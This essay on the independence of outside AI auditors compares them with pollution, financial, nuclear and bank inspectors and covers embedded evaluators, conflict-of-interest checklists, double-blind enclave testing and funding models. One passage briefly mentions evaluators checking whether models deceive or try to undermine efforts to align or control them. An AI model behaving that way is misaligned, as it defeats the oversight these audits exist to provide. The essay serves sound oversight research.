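The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the work or accept a bribe. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The researchers also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

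An AI regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a central fund in much the same way, but checking their work would be harder. A college can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, but a second team testing an AI model might get a different result because it gave the model better tools, or because the developer had updated the model since the first test. The developer would at least have to keep a copy of the version the auditor tested.

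Gujarat also had hundreds of plants to sample from. If six AI developers were each audited once a year, and each audit had a 20 percent chance of being fully repeated, about a quarter of years would have no repeats (0.8⁶ = 26 percent). Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would be better.

### Does rotation keep auditors honest?

Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports under the old system, since a plant could replace one lenient firm with another. Financial auditing provides more evidence on rotation. Supporters of rotation say that a new auditor may notice things the last one missed, and that auditors are more careful when they expect a successor to check the same accounts. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't yet know the company.

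Research on audit firms mostly favors opponents of rotation. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds found in 2002 that American companies' financial reports were of lower quality in an audit firm's first two or three years with a client than in later years, and that quality was no worse after nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy found in 2004 that fraudulent reporting was also more common in the first three years. These patterns don't prove that short tenure causes bad audits, because a company with something to hide may be more likely to change auditors.

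Changing the individual in charge seems more promising. China requires audit partners to rotate, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors there made more corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first. This fits both of the supporters' arguments. The United States requires the lead partner to be replaced after five years but lets the firm stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though some countries allow extensions.

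Changing firms also costs money. Large accounting firms surveyed by the US Government Accountability Office in 2003 estimated that mandatory rotation would raise the cost of a first-year audit by more than 20 percent. The firms had an interest in a high figure. But Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that in Italy, which has required rotation since 1975, departing firms charged more in their last year, and new firms offered a discount at first but more than recovered it later.

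Accounting researchers have also tested whether knowing a client's industry improves an audit. Balsam, Krishnan and Yang found in 2003 that companies whose auditors specialized in their industry showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Ten years later, Minutti-Meza compared specialists' clients with similar companies that had non-specialist auditors, and the difference largely disappeared, so the earlier result may have been due to differences between the clients.

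It would make sense to rotate the people who lead AI reviews but keep the same organization, with outgoing and incoming leads overlapping for a few weeks. A long limit on tenure, such as seven years, would have little effect for now because none of the main AI evaluators has existed that long and developers replace their models far more often.

### Inspectors who work inside the company

Embedded AI evaluators have older counterparts in nuclear power and banking. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a blog post critical of evaluators' ties to the industry, traces the idea to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two at each site. They work for the government, may not own shares in the plant's owner, and can stay at one site for at most seven years. The companies pay for most of the commission's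 work through fees, but they can't choose their inspectors or refuse to pay because of a bad report.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The corrosion had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The seven-year limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based more on reasoning about objectivity than on measured results.

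Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest American banks and generally move the lead examiner after about five years. That may be too late to prevent capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to review its bank supervision, and one person he interviewed described seeing signs of capture within weeks of starting the job.

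The best measurement of rotation in banking comes from alternating agencies rather than individual examiners. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many smaller banks on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi reported in 2014 that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The difference seemed to arise because state regulators gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. Two AI evaluators taking turns reviewing the same developer would allow the same kind of comparison, but with so few developers it would take years.

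Banks have also sometimes been able to choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency with a reputation for leniency that was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. One of those institutions, Washington Mutual, provided around 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. The agency's examiners recorded hundreds of problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors did little about them, and in 2008 it became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the agency. Fees alone don't explain the agency's weakness, because nuclear plants also pay their regulator. But Washington Mutual, unlike a nuclear plant, could have switched to another regulator and taken its fees with it.

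### Embedded evaluators at AI developers

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies publicly supported embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publishing results.

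Embedded evaluators' visits to OpenAI are short. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company tests for behavior such as deception. Visits this short leave less time than a seven-year posting for loyalties to form, but also less time to learn where the problems are. The evaluators may also want to be invited back.

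In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the four choices and is glad the program exists, but agrees that it doesn't give evaluators employee-level access. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can allow for what it couldn't examine.

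Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. That depends largely on what happens after an unfavorable report. Anthropic picked its own evaluators, and a promise of wide access would mean less if it could quietly replace an evaluator whose conclusions it disliked. It could reduce this worry by committing in advance to a fixed term, or by letting someone else choose any replacement.

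### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. Evaluators complete a checklist about the terms of their work, including whether the developer had organizational or financial control over them and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

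Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. The employment question covers only current jobs, so it misses a job someone left last month or an offer they are considering. Bak-Coleman's example is METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The team correctly answered that nobody worked for Anthropic at the time. METR disclosed the job talks itself, so the problem was the checklist rather than METR's openness.

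Many scientific journals also ask about competing interests from the recent past. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for instance, counts those from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could copy this rule and add a question about discussions of possible jobs.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the company under review from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. This could matter at OpenAI, because Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and also argues that AEF-1 is weak on friends and family, donors' stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' hopes of future access.

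The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter addresses some of these pressures. Its signatories want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. They also want to speak privately with a developer's staff, contact its board directly and have the same access as its highly privileged employees. They would let developers redact sensitive information only for a limited time.

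These conditions would help an evaluator already inside a company. But the letter calls on companies to embed suitable evaluators without proposing that anyone else choose them. In Gujarat, the equivalent would have been to improve auditors' pay and working conditions while plants still picked their auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

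### Testing a model without getting close

Evaluators form close relationships with developers partly because they need access to the models. Developers seldom give outsiders a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But if an evaluator tests the model through the developer's systems, the developer may see the questions, and they may end up in the training data for a later model. In August 2026, Google and several partners, including AVERI, announced a "double-blind" test meant to solve both problems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

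Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method:

1. One side rents a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, known as a secure enclave. It can turn the computer off but gets no other special powers.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which each side can check before sending anything.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each can hide parts of its code from the other, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
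4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results.

AVERI's staff tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, a 2024 trial run of the PySyft software with Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material.

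All these accounts come from organizations that took part. They describe how the test worked and openly discuss its weaknesses, but don't give the model's scores. Google found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source code, so nobody could inspect everything in the enclave, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. The evaluator therefore still had to trust the developer on some of the points that the method was supposed to remove from the developer's control.

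The method also does not prove that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. An evaluator could send harmless questions to both versions and compare the answers, but might miss a small change.

Even so, this method is useful because access doesn't have to depend on friendship. A university team with no contacts at Google could run such a test, and a second team could later repeat it with the same secret questions, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. The method would be less useful for investigations like the one METR and Redwood carried out after the Hugging Face attack, because a list of questions can't replace interviews with staff or months of internal records. It also doesn't settle who picks the evaluator.

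### Strict rules and a small pool of experts

Besides cooling-off periods, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms. Rules that exclude people can quickly shrink a small pool of experts. Suppose 100 people can competently test a model for a certain biological risk, and 40 of them work for developers. If a two-year cooling-off period excluded 20 of the rest and an equity ban excluded another 10, only 30 would remain. Some of those 30 would have a spouse who works for a developer or would not want the job.

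Medicine has a precedent for limiting the role of people with company ties instead of excluding them completely. The American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Equity may be easier to deal with because people can sell it, although shares in a private company can be hard to sell until the company goes public. The US government lets officials who must sell investments because of a conflict of interest postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved assets. Congress could offer AI auditors the same deferral.

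Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the job before working for a bank they examined. A similar rule could apply to people who leave an AI evaluator to join a developer they evaluated. It might discourage good candidates unless someone paid them while they waited, but a year's salary would be a very small expense compared with the harm from a missed danger.

### Who should pay?

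Accountants also limit how much of their income can come from one client. Brundage and colleagues discuss a benchmark of 10 to 15 percent of an auditor's revenue. Such a limit would affect specialists and generalists very differently.

An evaluator paid equally by five developers, with no other income, would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. To meet a 15 percent limit, it would have to get at least a quarter of its revenue from other sources, and to meet a 10 percent limit, at least half. A big accounting firm or a nonprofit with large donations could do this, but a small company that only audited frontier AI could not.

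The limit can also miss dependence inside a large firm. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account depended on it far more than the firm did. An AI auditor should therefore check how much each lead reviewer's pay and promotion depend on a single developer.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Each alternative replaces one kind of dependence with another:

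| Who pays | What improves | What could still influence the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, under a fixed contract of several years | The developer can't cut off payment after a bad report | Hope of renewal |
| Donors | No fee from the developer | Donors' opinions and investments |
| All developers, through a shared fund | No single developer controls the money | Pressure from developers as a group |
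| Government | The industry has no direct control | Elections and budget cuts |
| Insurers | The payer loses money if the audit misses a danger | Little interest in harms the policy doesn't cover |

The shared fund is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to developers. Developers would then neither choose nor directly pay their own auditors. But the fees would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide might stay out. Congress could make membership compulsory, or make it a condition of selling AI to the government.

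Random assignment would also have to account for expertise, since choosing among all accredited auditors might send a cybersecurity firm to test a model for biological weapons risks. The clearinghouse could list the qualified auditors for each risk, remove those with conflicts of interest and pick at random from the rest. This works better with a larger pool, because a developer could easily guess who was coming if only two organizations were left on the list.

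### Who inspects the auditors?

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing such companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its standards and budget.

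Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar nonprofit for AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public research on how good the audits are.

Inspections seem to improve financial audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the American board could inspect with those in countries that refused to allow inspections. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

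Tougher oversight can also reduce the number of auditors. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had tended to do worse work. Losing weak auditors helps when hundreds of others remain, but AI has so few evaluators that losing even three or four good ones to paperwork could leave some risks with nobody to test for them.

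The accounting board has had its own problems with capture. KPMG hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect, then reviewed those audits before the inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. The board also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the plan failed in the Senate.

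An AI version would be even easier to capture, because it might oversee only about ten auditors and would have to hire inspectors from the same small field. Two existing rules would help. By law, only two of the accounting board's five members may be accountants, so accountants can't outvote the other members. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated auditors' pollution readings were certified for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking. An AI board could likewise have universities or government laboratories repeat some of each auditor's tests, provided they didn't sell audits to developers.
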